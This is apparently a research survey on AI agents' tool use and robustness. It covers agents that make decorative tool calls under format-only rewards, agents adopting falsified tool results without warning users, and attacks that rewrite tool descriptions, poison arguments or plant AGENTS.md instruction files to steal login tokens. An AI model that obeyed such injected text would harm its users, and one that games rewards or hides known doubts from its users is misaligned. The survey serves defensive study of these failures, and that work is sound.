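A reward can also lead an agent to call a tool and then ignore its results. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a research agent whose reward depended only on the format of its output and its final answer. When trained with a larger set of tools, the agent made 94.6 percent of its calls to web search and only 3.2 percent to the browser, which reads the pages a search finds. Favoring one tool isn't a fault in itself, since that tool may be the most useful. But when the researchers replaced a tool's results with the single word "content", the agent often continued as if it had found the information. The paper gives an example of this but no rate.

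Calls like these are decorative, which is nearly the opposite of overreliance. The agent depends on making the call but not on what it returns, so an attacker who falsified the result would gain little.

As a remedy, Ma and colleagues made their agent declare whether each result was helpful and cite the passages it used. During training, software replaced some cited passages with unrelated text and rewarded the agent if it became less confident that they were useful. Adding an irrelevant tool also hurt the new agent less, lowering its score on a set of biomedical questions from 45.6 to 43.9, while the score of an agent trained with the usual reward fell from 38.9 to 31.8. The reward is not the only difference between the two, because the new agent had first learned from demonstrations by GPT-5.

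Agents also call tools when they do not need the results. *SAAS* (2026) compares two rewards on questions that the model could answer from memory. Under the baseline reward, which depended only on the final answer, the agent searched on practically all of these questions. A reward that took the model's own knowledge into account reduced the share to 60.6 percent. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), a model could enlarge part of a picture before answering. A bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used this tool increased both the calls that corrected mistakes and the calls that caused them. The bonus mainly taught the model to use the tool more often, not to recognize when it would help.

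Training does not always cause the excess tool calls. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B solved 90.2 percent of GSM8K problems without tools. After GRPO training with tools, it solved 90.8 percent and made 1.08 calls per problem, but it had made just as many calls before training, when a prompt only told it about the tools. On competition problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, calls rose after training from 0.20 to 0.93 per problem. Accuracy on these problems was 23.3 percent, compared with 10.0 percent without tools, so many of the added calls may have been useful.

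Chen and colleagues tried to discourage only the useless calls. In their method, at least two of every 16 training attempts use no tools, which shows whether the agent needs them. The method then multiplies the reward for an attempt by

$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-(c-c_{\min})}$$

where $d$ is the share of attempts that failed, $c$ is the number of calls in this attempt, and $c_{\min}$ is the smallest number in any successful attempt. If 14 of the 16 attempts succeed, one extra call cuts the reward to 45 percent of its normal value. If only two succeed, the reward stays at 92 percent, so the agent can still explore on hard questions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced searches on factual questions from an average of 2.87 to 2.08 compared with GRPO, and the answers improved. On mathematics, however, the average number of calls did not fall, at 0.96 with GRPO and 0.99 with the new method.

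Too much searching can also make answers worse. According to *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), models made 0.620 searches per question on average when 0.364 would have been enough. As they searched more, their accuracy at recognizing unanswerable questions fell from 52.3 to 46.3 percent.

### When it is reasonable to defer to a tool

Developers give agents tools because the tools often have better information than the model, and an agent that always ignored them would lose that information. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, measured how much an agent gains from good search results and loses from bad ones. They kept the prompt and available actions the same and changed only what the search returned. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

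| Model | Good results | No information | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |

These scores indicate how reliable a search tool must be before it is worth using. If a share $q$ of tasks have good results and the rest have misleading ones, Qwen does better with the tool when

$$44.8q + 4.7(1-q) > 22.3$$

which means $q$ must be above about 44 percent. For GPT-4o the threshold is about 79 percent, because it already knows more and has less to gain. The same degree of trust can therefore be sensible for a weak model and excessive for a strong one.

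This calculation assumes that every result in a bad task is misleading. When only the first search returned misleading results and later ones worked normally, Qwen still scored 39.1. A low score also does not prove that the agent accepted false information. When given misleading results, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight permitted steps, so it probably often ran out of steps while still looking for an answer.

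### False results from three tools

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly whether agents accept false results. The researchers tested 14 models with web search, a code executor and a *sub-agent*, a second language model that an agent can delegate work to. The agents answered 418 factual questions by searching the web, solved 300 arithmetic problems by running code, and summarized books and scientific papers from the sub-agent's reports. The researchers let each tool produce a normal result and then changed only the part that mattered for the answer.

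The *adoption rate* is the share of cases in which the false content reached the agent's final answer, out of all cases in which a tool returned it. Some adoption is unavoidable, since an agent that cannot answer correctly without the tool has little basis for rejecting a plausible result. The *override rate* is therefore the adoption rate on items the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages over the 14 models, in percent.

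| Tool | False result | Right without the tool | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible wrong answer | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Web search | Invented name or absurd number | 54.7 | 36.9 | 26.8 |
| Web search | Answer to an unrelated question | 54.7 | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| Sub-agent | False claim replacing a true one | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Sub-agent | False claim added to true ones | 28.8 | 27.3 | 19.9 |
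| Code executor | Number wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |
| Code executor | Number wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 85.3 | 24.5 | 22.7 |

Plausible but wrong search results, such as ones naming the former chancellor Olaf Scholz as Germany's current chancellor, replaced more than half of the answers that the models could give correctly by themselves. Agents noticed many of the stranger errors, but they still accepted unrelated answers, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, in about one case in eight.

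The override rate only partly separates ignorance from overreliance, because the researchers know that the model's own answer was right and the agent does not. Suppose an agent's memory is right 80 percent of the time, a search is right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Cases where only the search is right will be almost five times as common as cases where only the memory is right. An agent that can't tell which one is wrong does best by following the search whenever they disagree, but its override rate would then be 100 percent.

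This defense is strongest for facts that change, such as who holds an office. It is less convincing for stable facts, where the average override rate was also above half. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after a false search result. However, the researchers had removed the right answer from the altered search results, so no source contradicted the false one. An attacker who planted a single false page among accurate ones would probably succeed less often.

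Relying on the tool is harder to justify for arithmetic, since the models could check the numbers themselves. The GPT models solved 85 to 94 percent of the problems without the tool, but accepted a slightly wrong number on 49 to 60 percent of the problems they could solve. In a comparison of six models, agents adopted 40.2 percent of false numbers from the code executor but only 1.8 percent when the user supplied the same numbers in the prompt. This gap may reflect greater trust in tools, but the tool prompt also instructed agents to use the code executor, and the two conditions differed in other ways. For web search, adoption was about the same in both conditions.

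False results do more damage when a task needs several tools. In 54 tasks, six models had to find a literary fact, look up its value in a table and use that value in a calculation. When the tools returned correct results, the models' accuracy was 98.4 to 98.8 percent, depending on whether they used web search or the sub-agent to find the fact. It fell to between 19.8 and 26.2 percent when the tools returned both a false fact and a false calculation. Agents would score about this if they accepted each false result roughly half the time, because they have to reject both to get the right answer.

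### Larger models and reasoning

Yang, Song and colleagues repeated the test with plausible search results on four frontier models, using 90 of the questions, and found that these stronger models were vulnerable too.

| Model | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2 | 40.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9 | 34.9 |

These rates are lower than the averages for the 14 other models, but the comparison is rough because the frontier models answered fewer questions, and one correct answer without the tool was enough to count an item toward the override rate. The samples are small enough that the 95 percent interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6 to 54.5 percent.

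Within a family of models, the larger one usually adopted fewer false search results. The Gemma model with 12 billion parameters adopted 78.9 percent of them, and the one with 31 billion adopted 66.0 percent. Reasoning before answering helped more, lowering adoption from 75.7 to 57.7 percent in the larger Qwen model and from 81.9 to 63.1 percent in the smaller. Neither size nor reasoning helped with every tool. GPT-OSS-120B adopted more false numbers from the code executor than GPT-OSS-20B did, and reasoning slightly raised both Qwen models' override rates with the sub-agent. Resistance to one tool's errors also does not reliably predict resistance to another's. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9 percent of the slightly wrong numbers but 67.7 percent of the plausible false search results.

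Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, seem to find the opposite trend, with stronger models deferring more to their tools. Their agents sorted scientific papers by subject and could consult a neural network that predicts a paper's subject partly from its citations. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters gave the same answer as the network 60 percent of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model, which Wang and Vemuri describe as a parrot, did so 98 percent of the time.

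Following this network was often the best choice. It reported its real predictions, and although some were wrong, it was more accurate on every group of papers than the 7-billion-parameter model working alone. Two other models of similar size, from the Mistral and OLMo families, agreed with the network only 53 and 60 percent of the time. They were right on 32 and 36 percent of papers, while the network was right on 49 percent. Wang and Vemuri also calculate what the agent lost by deferring, but they compare it with a selector that always picks the best option for each paper, including a tool the agent did not have.

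The agent could request a score indicating when the network was likely to be wrong, but for 83 percent of the papers it made only one call, just enough to get the predicted subject. That suggests carelessness, but the rise in agreement may still mean only that larger models learned to use a good tool. The rise doesn't contradict the finding that larger models usually adopt fewer false search results, because a model can rely more on a tool when the tool's output is genuine and still be better at rejecting falsified results.

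### Doubts without warnings

Agents sometimes notice a problem and pass on the false result anyway. Yang, Song and colleagues examined the written reasoning of two Qwen models in cases where the models adopted a slightly wrong number from the code executor. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9 percent of cases for one model and 96.0 percent for the other, and it contained the correct value in 73.0 and 64.2 percent, respectively. Across all 14 models, only 4.2 percent of final answers that adopted false content from a search or the code executor included a warning to the user. Most of those warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, and the rate for the other 13 models was 1.5 percent.

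Instructing agents to act on their doubts helped only a little. The table shows how two prompts affected the percentage of plausible false results that six models adopted.

| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 39.0 | 40.2 |
| Compare results with what you know | 67.6 | 29.3 | 31.2 |
| Verify conflicts with more tool calls | 70.0 | 35.2 | 30.4 |

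Comparing results with prior knowledge lowered adoption most for web search and the sub-agent, but it also made agents reject good information. Their accuracy with correct search results fell from 94.2 to 90.9 percent. Verification did not have this drawback.

Reliability labels had a small effect too. Agents told to consider the labels adopted 74.9 percent of false search results labeled "High" reliability and 70.3 percent of those labeled "Low". In practice, someone would also have to know which results to label unreliable.

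Even a perfect detector of false results would not always lead to the right answer. Zhang and colleagues tested a check that repeated each query and accepted only consistent results. With Qwen2.5-7B, it rejected nearly all the corrupted results, but the final answers improved only modestly because the model then had to rely on its own limited knowledge. The check made Llama-3.1-8B worse. That model had almost no knowledge of its own to use, scoring only 2.9 without information from the search.

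Yang, Song and colleagues also examined the internal activity of three models after the code executor had returned a result. A simple classifier could use this activity to distinguish correct from false results almost perfectly. The models evidently represented some difference between the two, even though they often used the false number. Shifting the activity along that difference made the models use false results less often, but the strongest shifts also lowered accuracy when the results were correct.

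Further training had mixed effects. The researchers trained three models on search tasks, then measured how often the models adopted plausible but false search results. One method taught the models to imitate successful examples, including some that resisted false results. Another taught them to prefer a response that resisted the false answer to one that adopted it. A third, GRPO, rewarded correct answers whether the search results were true or false.

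| Model | Before | Imitation | Preference | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 83.1 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 80.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.8 | 78.6 | 67.4 | 71.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67.2 | 71.6 | 66.1 | 68.1 |

The training results are the closest these experiments come to testing whether specialization makes agents trust false results. GRPO had no consistent effect. It raised adoption of false results in two models and lowered it in the third, each time by at most 2.5 points. Imitation raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate by almost ten points, although its examples included cases where a model successfully resisted false results. But the training was meant to reduce overreliance, and both the preference method and GRPO exposed models to false results. Ordinary tool training, in which the results are nearly always reliable, would give a model less reason to question them.

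## Attacks on agents' tools, in tests and in deployed products

Agents choose tools by reading descriptions that the tools' suppliers write, so a tool can mislead an agent before it returns any result. In tests, rewriting these descriptions made agents choose the tools far more often, and could change what the agents did with them. Attackers have also turned deployed AI tools against their users. Few cases are known, and most stemmed more from misplaced trust and broad permissions than from specialized training.

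### How an agent chooses a tool

Each tool in an agent's list has a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of parameters, which are the blanks the agent fills in to use the tool. A weather tool might have one parameter, for the city. An *argument* is the value the agent fills in, such as "Paris".

Many agents get these entries through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. A developer publishes a program called an MCP server, which supplies the names, descriptions and parameters of its tools to any agent that supports the protocol. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model receives its developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and earlier results as one sequence of text. The model's design does not strictly separate the parts it should obey from the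 parts it should only read.

Publishing a tool is easy. According to Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, one platform had more than 20,000 tools about a year after it opened. Several tools often do the same job, and the agent has little besides their descriptions to help it choose. The share of requests for which it chooses tool $t$ is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{agent calls } t \mid s, D, q_i)$$

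where $s$ is the developer's instructions, $D$ is the list of tool entries, and $q_1, \dots, q_n$ are the users' requests. A supplier cannot change $s$ or the requests, but it writes its own entry in $D$.

### Advertising to an agent

*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a supplier can gain by rewriting that entry. It used ten tasks, such as forecasting the weather or checking an email address, each with five real tools and 100 requests. An agent with no preference would choose each tool 20 percent of the time.

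The attacker in this study is an ordinary supplier in an online marketplace. It can change its tool's name and description but not the parameters. It sees the competing tools, a sample of requests and how often agents choose its tool, but may not know which model the agents use. A language model proposed up to ten versions of the name and description, and the attacker kept the most successful one. For comparison, the researchers also added the same passage of praise and invented endorsements to every target tool's description. As a defense, they had the agent's own model reword all the descriptions in neutral language. The table shows how often agents chose the attacker's tool, as a percentage.

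| Model | No attack | ToolTweak | ToolTweak, reworded | Fixed praise | Fixed praise, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.1 | 81.6 | 48.6 | 68.6 | 30.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 18.9 | 73.6 | 63.3 | 76.4 | 37.5 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9 | 50.7 | 32.7 | 89.4 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.8 | 48.6 | 30.1 | 56.1 | 21.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9 | 45.9 | 34.3 | 61.2 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 33.9 | 27.2 | 38.1 | 20.4 |

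Choosing the best of several versions and scoring it on the same requests slightly overstates the attack's success, but chance can't explain a rise from 20 to 82 percent. The crude praise worked better than the automated search on five of the six models. The agents apparently treated a supplier's claims about its own product as evidence.

Rewording helped every model, though an attacker who prepared for it recovered some of the loss and reached 59.7 percent with DeepSeek. The other defense was a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. The experiments do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that this filter reduces the bias. The attackers' descriptions were about as predictable as the real ones, so no threshold could separate them. But the attackers' descriptions were usually longer, so a filter that considered both length and perplexity might work.

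The clearest evidence of a narrow dependency comes from a smaller test, in which the agent chose between two tools at very different rates even though they were identical except for the number 1 or 2 at the end of their names. Rewording the tools' descriptions neutrally would not remove this preference, because the names would stay the same.

When an agent picks the best-advertised of five equally good tools, that tool's supplier gains, since many suppliers charge per use, and its competitors lose. The user is in danger only when the chosen tool does something harmful.

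### Attacking an agent sight unseen

In *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026), Dai, Sun and Tao assume an attacker with such a tool and much less information. This attacker cannot query the target agent or see its instructions, its users' requests or its exact set of tools. The attacker studies public tools, tests descriptions on a substitute model and publishes an imitation of a particular harmless tool, aiming to get agents to choose it over the original for the same job.

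When the target agent used Llama-3.3-70B, the same model the attacker had practiced on, it chose the imitation from among ten tools 88.7 percent of the time on one collection of tasks and 87.9 percent on another. With 20 tools, it chose the imitation 80.1 percent of the time on both. The descriptions also worked on four models that the attacker had not practiced on, GPT-5 and three from the Qwen family. They succeeded 81.9 percent of the time on average across these models, and most often on GPT-5, at 92.1 percent.

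These figures are less dramatic than they look, because an agent with no preference between the original and the imitation would choose the imitation about half the time. The 88 percent should therefore be compared with 50 percent. Two of the older attacks in the study scored between 43 and 48 percent with ten tools, which is no better than chance. A harder version of the test, in which three harmless tools could do the job, is more convincing. The agent still chose the imitation 75.9 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

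Five automatic detectors flagged at most 4.3 percent of the new descriptions in one of the collections. One of them, a language model, caught 85 percent of the descriptions from an older attack that gave the agent explicit orders. Human readers ranked six descriptions from most to least suspicious, and gave the new attack's description an average rank of 4.00 and the harmless original 4.03. Some agent programs show the user a tool's description and ask for permission before running the tool, and a user who can't tell the imitation from the original will probably approve it.

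For an attack to succeed, an agent must choose the attacker's tool, but Hu, Jia and colleagues note that a user must also install it and its code must do something harmful. They had language models write such code for a few cents per tool or less. Once an agent runs the tool, the code has the agent's access to files, which may contain passwords. Dai, Sun and Tao built no harmful tools, so their success rate covers only the agent's choice of tool.

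### Changing what the agent asks for

An attacker can also manipulate the arguments an agent passes to a tool. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the payment tool's description could lead the agent to enter the attacker's account as the recipient. The tool would then work as designed but send the money to the attacker.

Dai and colleagues tested this on 109 tasks from three existing benchmarks. Their attacker controls a tool's description and knows its parameters. The attacker can practice on an agent but does not know the real requests or have access to the target model's internals. An attack succeeds only if the agent calls the attacker's tool with the attacker's chosen value. The six main models included GPT-5.6-Luna, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3.8-27B.

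The study's headline success rate is 95.3 percent, although its table gives 93.8. The figure is for MSB, the most favorable benchmark, where the reported rates imply only 16 tasks. The average success rate, counting only attacks that also got past five detectors, was 81.5 percent on MCP-SafetyBench and 63.8 percent on MCPTox, which supplied most of the tasks.

In MSB and MCP-SafetyBench, the user's request doesn't specify the value, so the agent has to find one, and documentation is a normal place to look for a default. Users in MCPTox state the value they want, such as a particular file, so an agent that replaces it with one from the tool's description has plainly made a mistake. Some of the difference between MCPTox's lower score and the others comes from the detectors, so the lower score doesn't by itself show that agents seldom make this mistake. The table gives the success rates for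 Qwen3.8-27B, in percent.

| Benchmark | No defense | Five detectors | Filter on arguments and results | All defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSB | 93.8 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 81.2 |
| MCP-SafetyBench | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.9 | 66.7 |
| MCPTox | 88.0 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 50.7 |

Without any defense, the description overrode the user's stated value in 88 percent of the MCPTox tests. The last column shows results with two further defenses added. One repeats the user's request as a reminder, and the other runs the task again without the request to see whether the agent makes the same call. Together, the defenses cut the success rate on MCPTox to about half. They worked much better against cruder attacks, and stopped every attack that used fixed templates of explicit commands. The new descriptions are harder to detect because they read like ordinary documentation.

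### Three demonstrations, one attempt and one theft

The earliest case outside these studies is an April 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs, which showed that one MCP tool's description could change how an agent used its other tools. According to Sneh and colleagues, an attacker could use this to read secrets and private messages and send them elsewhere. The attack could exploit a tool that its supplier altered after users had begun to trust it, in which case a user who checked the description only at installation would have missed the change.

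A second demonstration, reported in *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), showed that a separate browser extension could imitate a user's click and make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read the user's email, documents and calendar. The security company Manifold Security found that the assistant's software did not check whether a click was real. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, it read them silently. This serious flaw lies in the software around the model, so even a model with perfect judgment would have received the same forged request.

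Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes an attempted attack on a customer's computer through a text file named AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder. Coding agents read files with this name when they start work in a folder, and follow them as instructions. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions for the agent to install a known malicious software package. Forever's monitoring software stopped the agent before any of the package's code ran.

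The company then demonstrated the attack in its own tests. In *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, Markovic (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90 percent of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute for the package. Anthropic's Claude Code was harder to fool, but a different file made it send its traffic, including the user's login token, to an outside server about 50 percent of the time. The percentages come from different attacks, so they do not measure which agent is safer.

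Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, notes that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures. The company showed that a website could put an AGENTS.md file on a visitor's computer without a click. It did not establish that the customer's file arrived that way, and nobody knows how it did.

The only actual loss among these cases is the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. Binance's *Security Incident Update* put the loss at about $6.3 billion, of which the company and its partners had frozen about $3 billion. The attackers had compromised engineers' computers with a fake job interview and with software hidden in an advertisement. They also used one of Binance's internal AI tools.

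How much the AI tool mattered is less clear. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company and was commenting from outside the investigation, says the attackers used the tool on October 20 to help them reach two more engineers' computers. He considers this the new element in the attack. The other steps, which included a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused passwords and an overly broad permission, were familiar, and he says that "none of it required a model".

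His description would fit an attacker who tricked the tool with misleading text, but also one who used it as designed with an engineer's stolen access. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, reports that the exchange rebuilt systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials, which is the usual response to stolen access whether or not AI is involved. The theft shows that a company's AI tools can help an intruder, but it is not good evidence that a model depended on a narrow input.

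### Package names that models invent

Coding agents may have a weakness that attackers can exploit without planting text. A language model sometimes writes code that depends on a software package that does not exist. If the model tends to invent the same name, an attacker can register a package under that name and wait for an agent to install it.

In the Forever case, attackers had made the package, function-color, as part of a campaign that went unnoticed for about two years, and the agent got the name from the planted file. The case therefore does not show an attack through package names that models invent. To show one, investigators would need evidence that models were already producing the name before the attacker registered it, and that agents or their users then installed the package because a model had produced its name. Download counts alone would not be enough, since automated systems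 also download packages.

Such a case would be a clear example of an exploitable narrow dependency, because the attacker would rely on a regularity in the model's own output without having to give the model any instructions. Determining whether specialized coding models are worse in this respect would require comparing them with the general models they came from.

### Narrow dependencies and misplaced authority

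The attacks on tool choice best fit the idea of a narrow dependency. A number in a tool's name or a boast in its description changes which tool an agent chooses, although the tools do the same job. Agents reasonably rely on descriptions, since they have almost nothing else to go on, but they are vulnerable because they also give weight to details that aren't reliable signs of quality.

The Invariant demonstration shows a more general failure to separate instructions from data. A tool's description should only explain that tool, but the agent let it direct the use of other tools. Replacing the wording would not solve this, since an attacker could phrase the same order in many other ways. The attack on arguments can involve either failure. The agent relies too much on one source of information when the user has left a value open, and it lets a supplier overrule the user when the user has stated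 the value.

The instruction file is a different case, because Codex was supposed to obey it. A product could refuse to take instructions from a folder that websites can write to, or ask the user first, so Forever is too generous when it argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because the agents worked as designed. But Forever is right that better recognition of instructions would not help. The agent correctly recognized the file as instructions, and its mistake was to treat them as approved by the user.

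Software cannot easily distinguish injected instructions from legitimate ones using the text alone. Dai and colleagues report that DataSentinel, a detector built to find injected instructions, flagged between 85.5 and 100 percent of harmless tool descriptions. Documentation tells its reader what to do, so a program that searches for commands can misclassify it as an attack. Information about who wrote a text and what that person is allowed to decide has to come from outside the text.

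### Whether specialized training plays a part

None of these experiments compares an agent trained to use tools with the same model before that training. The training trivially creates the weakness, since the model could not call the wrong tool before it learned to call tools at all. The experiments do not show whether further training makes agents more sensitive to tools' names and promotional claims. It might, since agents can learn to search the web in response to an irrelevant tag. It might also teach them which claims to ignore, if the training included tools that performed worse than their descriptions claimed.

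Meta-SecAlign is a pair of Llama models that Meta specialized for security by training them further to resist prompt injection. The attack on arguments succeeded against them about as often as against ordinary Llama models of the same size, counting only attacks that the detectors missed.

| Model | MSB | MCP-SafetyBench | MCPTox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 93.8 | 72.2 | 62.7 |
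| Meta-SecAlign, 8 billion | 100.0 | 72.2 | 59.5 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 100.0 | 83.3 | 62.2 |
| Meta-SecAlign, 70 billion | 100.0 | 88.9 | 56.0 |

On the two smaller benchmarks, every difference is a single task. The security training seems to have had little effect either way. Training a model to distrust outside material such as web pages may not carry over to tool descriptions, because these usually arrive alongside the developer's own instructions.

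Training against this attack worked better. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B to prefer correct tool calls over ones that followed a poisoned description. The attack's success rate fell from 84.4 to 37.8 percent, and nine other attacks also became much less effective. But the narrower training made the model less useful when nobody was attacking it. It chose the right tool in 78.0 percent of cases, down from 93.3 percent, though its general knowledge did not change. Dai and colleagues did not report testing the model against an attacker newly trained to beat it, which is how the defended Go programs were defeated.

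In the deployed cases, the access people gave the systems mattered more than any narrow training. The coding agents could install software and change settings, and the Binance attackers benefited from an overly broad permission. A general model with the same access would give attackers much the same opportunity.

### What incident reports leave out

A success rate in a test is based on a known number of attempts, but an incident report usually describes one case, without counting the agents that ignored a similar attack or the attacks that nobody noticed. Forever states that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. This suggests how many companies are exposed, at least among those that buy such monitoring, but not how many have had a malicious file planted there.

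The publicly known cases are also a biased sample. Security companies have a commercial reason to publicize attacks they stopped, while victims may have reasons to keep quiet. Segal points out that, to report the attack, an employee who fell for a fake job interview would have to admit to looking for another job. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

Hu, Jia and colleagues found that existing scanners miss many malicious tools and flag many harmless ones, so scanning the tool platforms may not give a better count. Even a moderately good scanner would give a misleading figure if malicious tools are rare. Suppose that 20 of 20,000 tools are malicious, and that a scanner catches half of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. It would report about 1,009 suspicious tools, of which 10 were malicious.

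## Comparisons across many models of capability, accuracy and robustness

In most comparisons, the best-performing models have not been the most vulnerable. They would tend to be if optimizing a system for performance made it easier to attack. Larger image classifiers resist altered pictures better than smaller ones, and the most capable agents seem to resist prompt injection at least as well as weaker ones, although the opposite was true on one benchmark. However, classifiers trained to withstand attacks have almost always been less accurate on ordinary pictures.

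### The accuracy that robust classifiers give up

Papers on adversarial training usually report a robust network's accuracy with and without an attack, but rarely the accuracy of a comparable ordinary network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust image classifiers from 2018 to 2024 with comparable ordinary networks. The robust classifiers come from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack.

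The accuracy gap is the robust classifier's clean accuracy minus that of an ordinary reference model, so a negative gap means the robust classifier is less accurate. The table gives average accuracies in percent and average gaps in percentage points. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Pictures and attack limit | Robust models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to median ordinary model | Gap to same or related design | Gap to same design only |
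|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The measured accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models depends heavily on which ordinary model is used for comparison. The most robust ImageNet classifier gets 78.8 percent of ordinary pictures right, 12.2 points below the best ordinary model but only 3.8 points below the median one. Neither gap isolates the effect of adversarial training, because the best ordinary models have different designs and the median depends on which models happen to be on the leaderboard. ImageNet scores there range from 38.1 to 91.0 percent.

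Comparing networks of the same design is fairer, but for many designs nobody has published the score of an ordinary network, so Bunzel used a related design for 94 of the robust models. This substitution seems to have caused an error on CIFAR-100. The most robust model there is 75.13 percent accurate, and Bunzel places it 20.21 points below its reference, so the reference must score 95.34 percent. That is exactly the substitute network's score on CIFAR-10, which is much easier. Two common ordinary networks in the CIFAR-100 comparison score only 73 and 81 percent. The average loss of 17.5 points is therefore probably too high. The 14.0 points from exact matches is a safer figure, although it is based on only ten models.

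Other choices may make robust models' loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. For common ImageNet designs, Bunzel used scores for ordinary models from an older training recipe, although an improved one was available. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models in the per-pixel comparisons were also trained on extra data, which may have made up for some of the accuracy they lost.

The paper's tables are more reliable than its figure captions. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64 percent clean accuracy, but the tables give an average of 87.5 percent. Bunzel also calls the gap "universally negative", but the tables include an ImageNet model that beat an ordinary network of the same design by 0.39 points.

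### Why the measured cost may not be necessary

The theorem about unavoidable trade-offs covers every possible classifier for an artificial task, whereas Bunzel compares only classifiers that people have trained. These can lose accuracy because they are too small or were trained on too few examples or with a poor method.

The loss of clean accuracy in robust models has shrunk over time, so not all of it is unavoidable. The average clean accuracy of new robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6 percent in 2019 to 77.4 percent in 2024. The gap between that average and the best ordinary model fell from 25.0 to 13.7 percentage points, even though the best ordinary model also improved. The comparison includes no robust models from after 2024, so it cannot show how large the gap is now.

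Training on a much larger scale has further reduced the loss of accuracy. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a robust ImageNet classifier from 2024 with about a billion parameters, trained on about five billion examples. It was right on 83.9 percent of ordinary pictures and 71 percent of attacked ones, compared with 78.8 and 62.1 percent for the most robust ImageNet model in VanillaBench under the same attack limit. Both numbers improved, so at least part of the earlier loss was avoidable. The classifier was still seven points less accurate than the best ordinary model, and nobody knows how much of that difference will remain.

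Among robust classifiers, the more robust models also tend to be more accurate. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the per-pixel limit have an average clean accuracy of 93.7 percent, compared with 87.5 percent for all 98. The other three groups in the table show the same pattern. Adversarial training probably reduced the accuracy of each of these networks, but better designs, more data and larger networks can improve both accuracy and robustness. The two can therefore be positively correlated across models even if adversarial training makes any one model less accurate.

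### Larger models

Strong attacks defeat ordinary classifiers almost every time, so researchers need milder alterations to find differences between them. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models with roughly 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The alterations included random changes of color, translucent geometric patterns, common kinds of image damage and changes of artistic style. The attack success rate was the share of correctly classified pictures that a model got wrong after the alteration. A joint fit to model size and training data gave

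$$\text{success rate} = 137.67 - 12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters}) - 0.46\log_{10}(\text{training images})$$

A model ten times as large was fooled about 12.5 points less often, while ten times as many training images changed the rate by only half a point. When the researchers fitted the rate to the amount of data alone, the same increase in images appeared to help by 3.2 points, partly because larger models usually train on more data.

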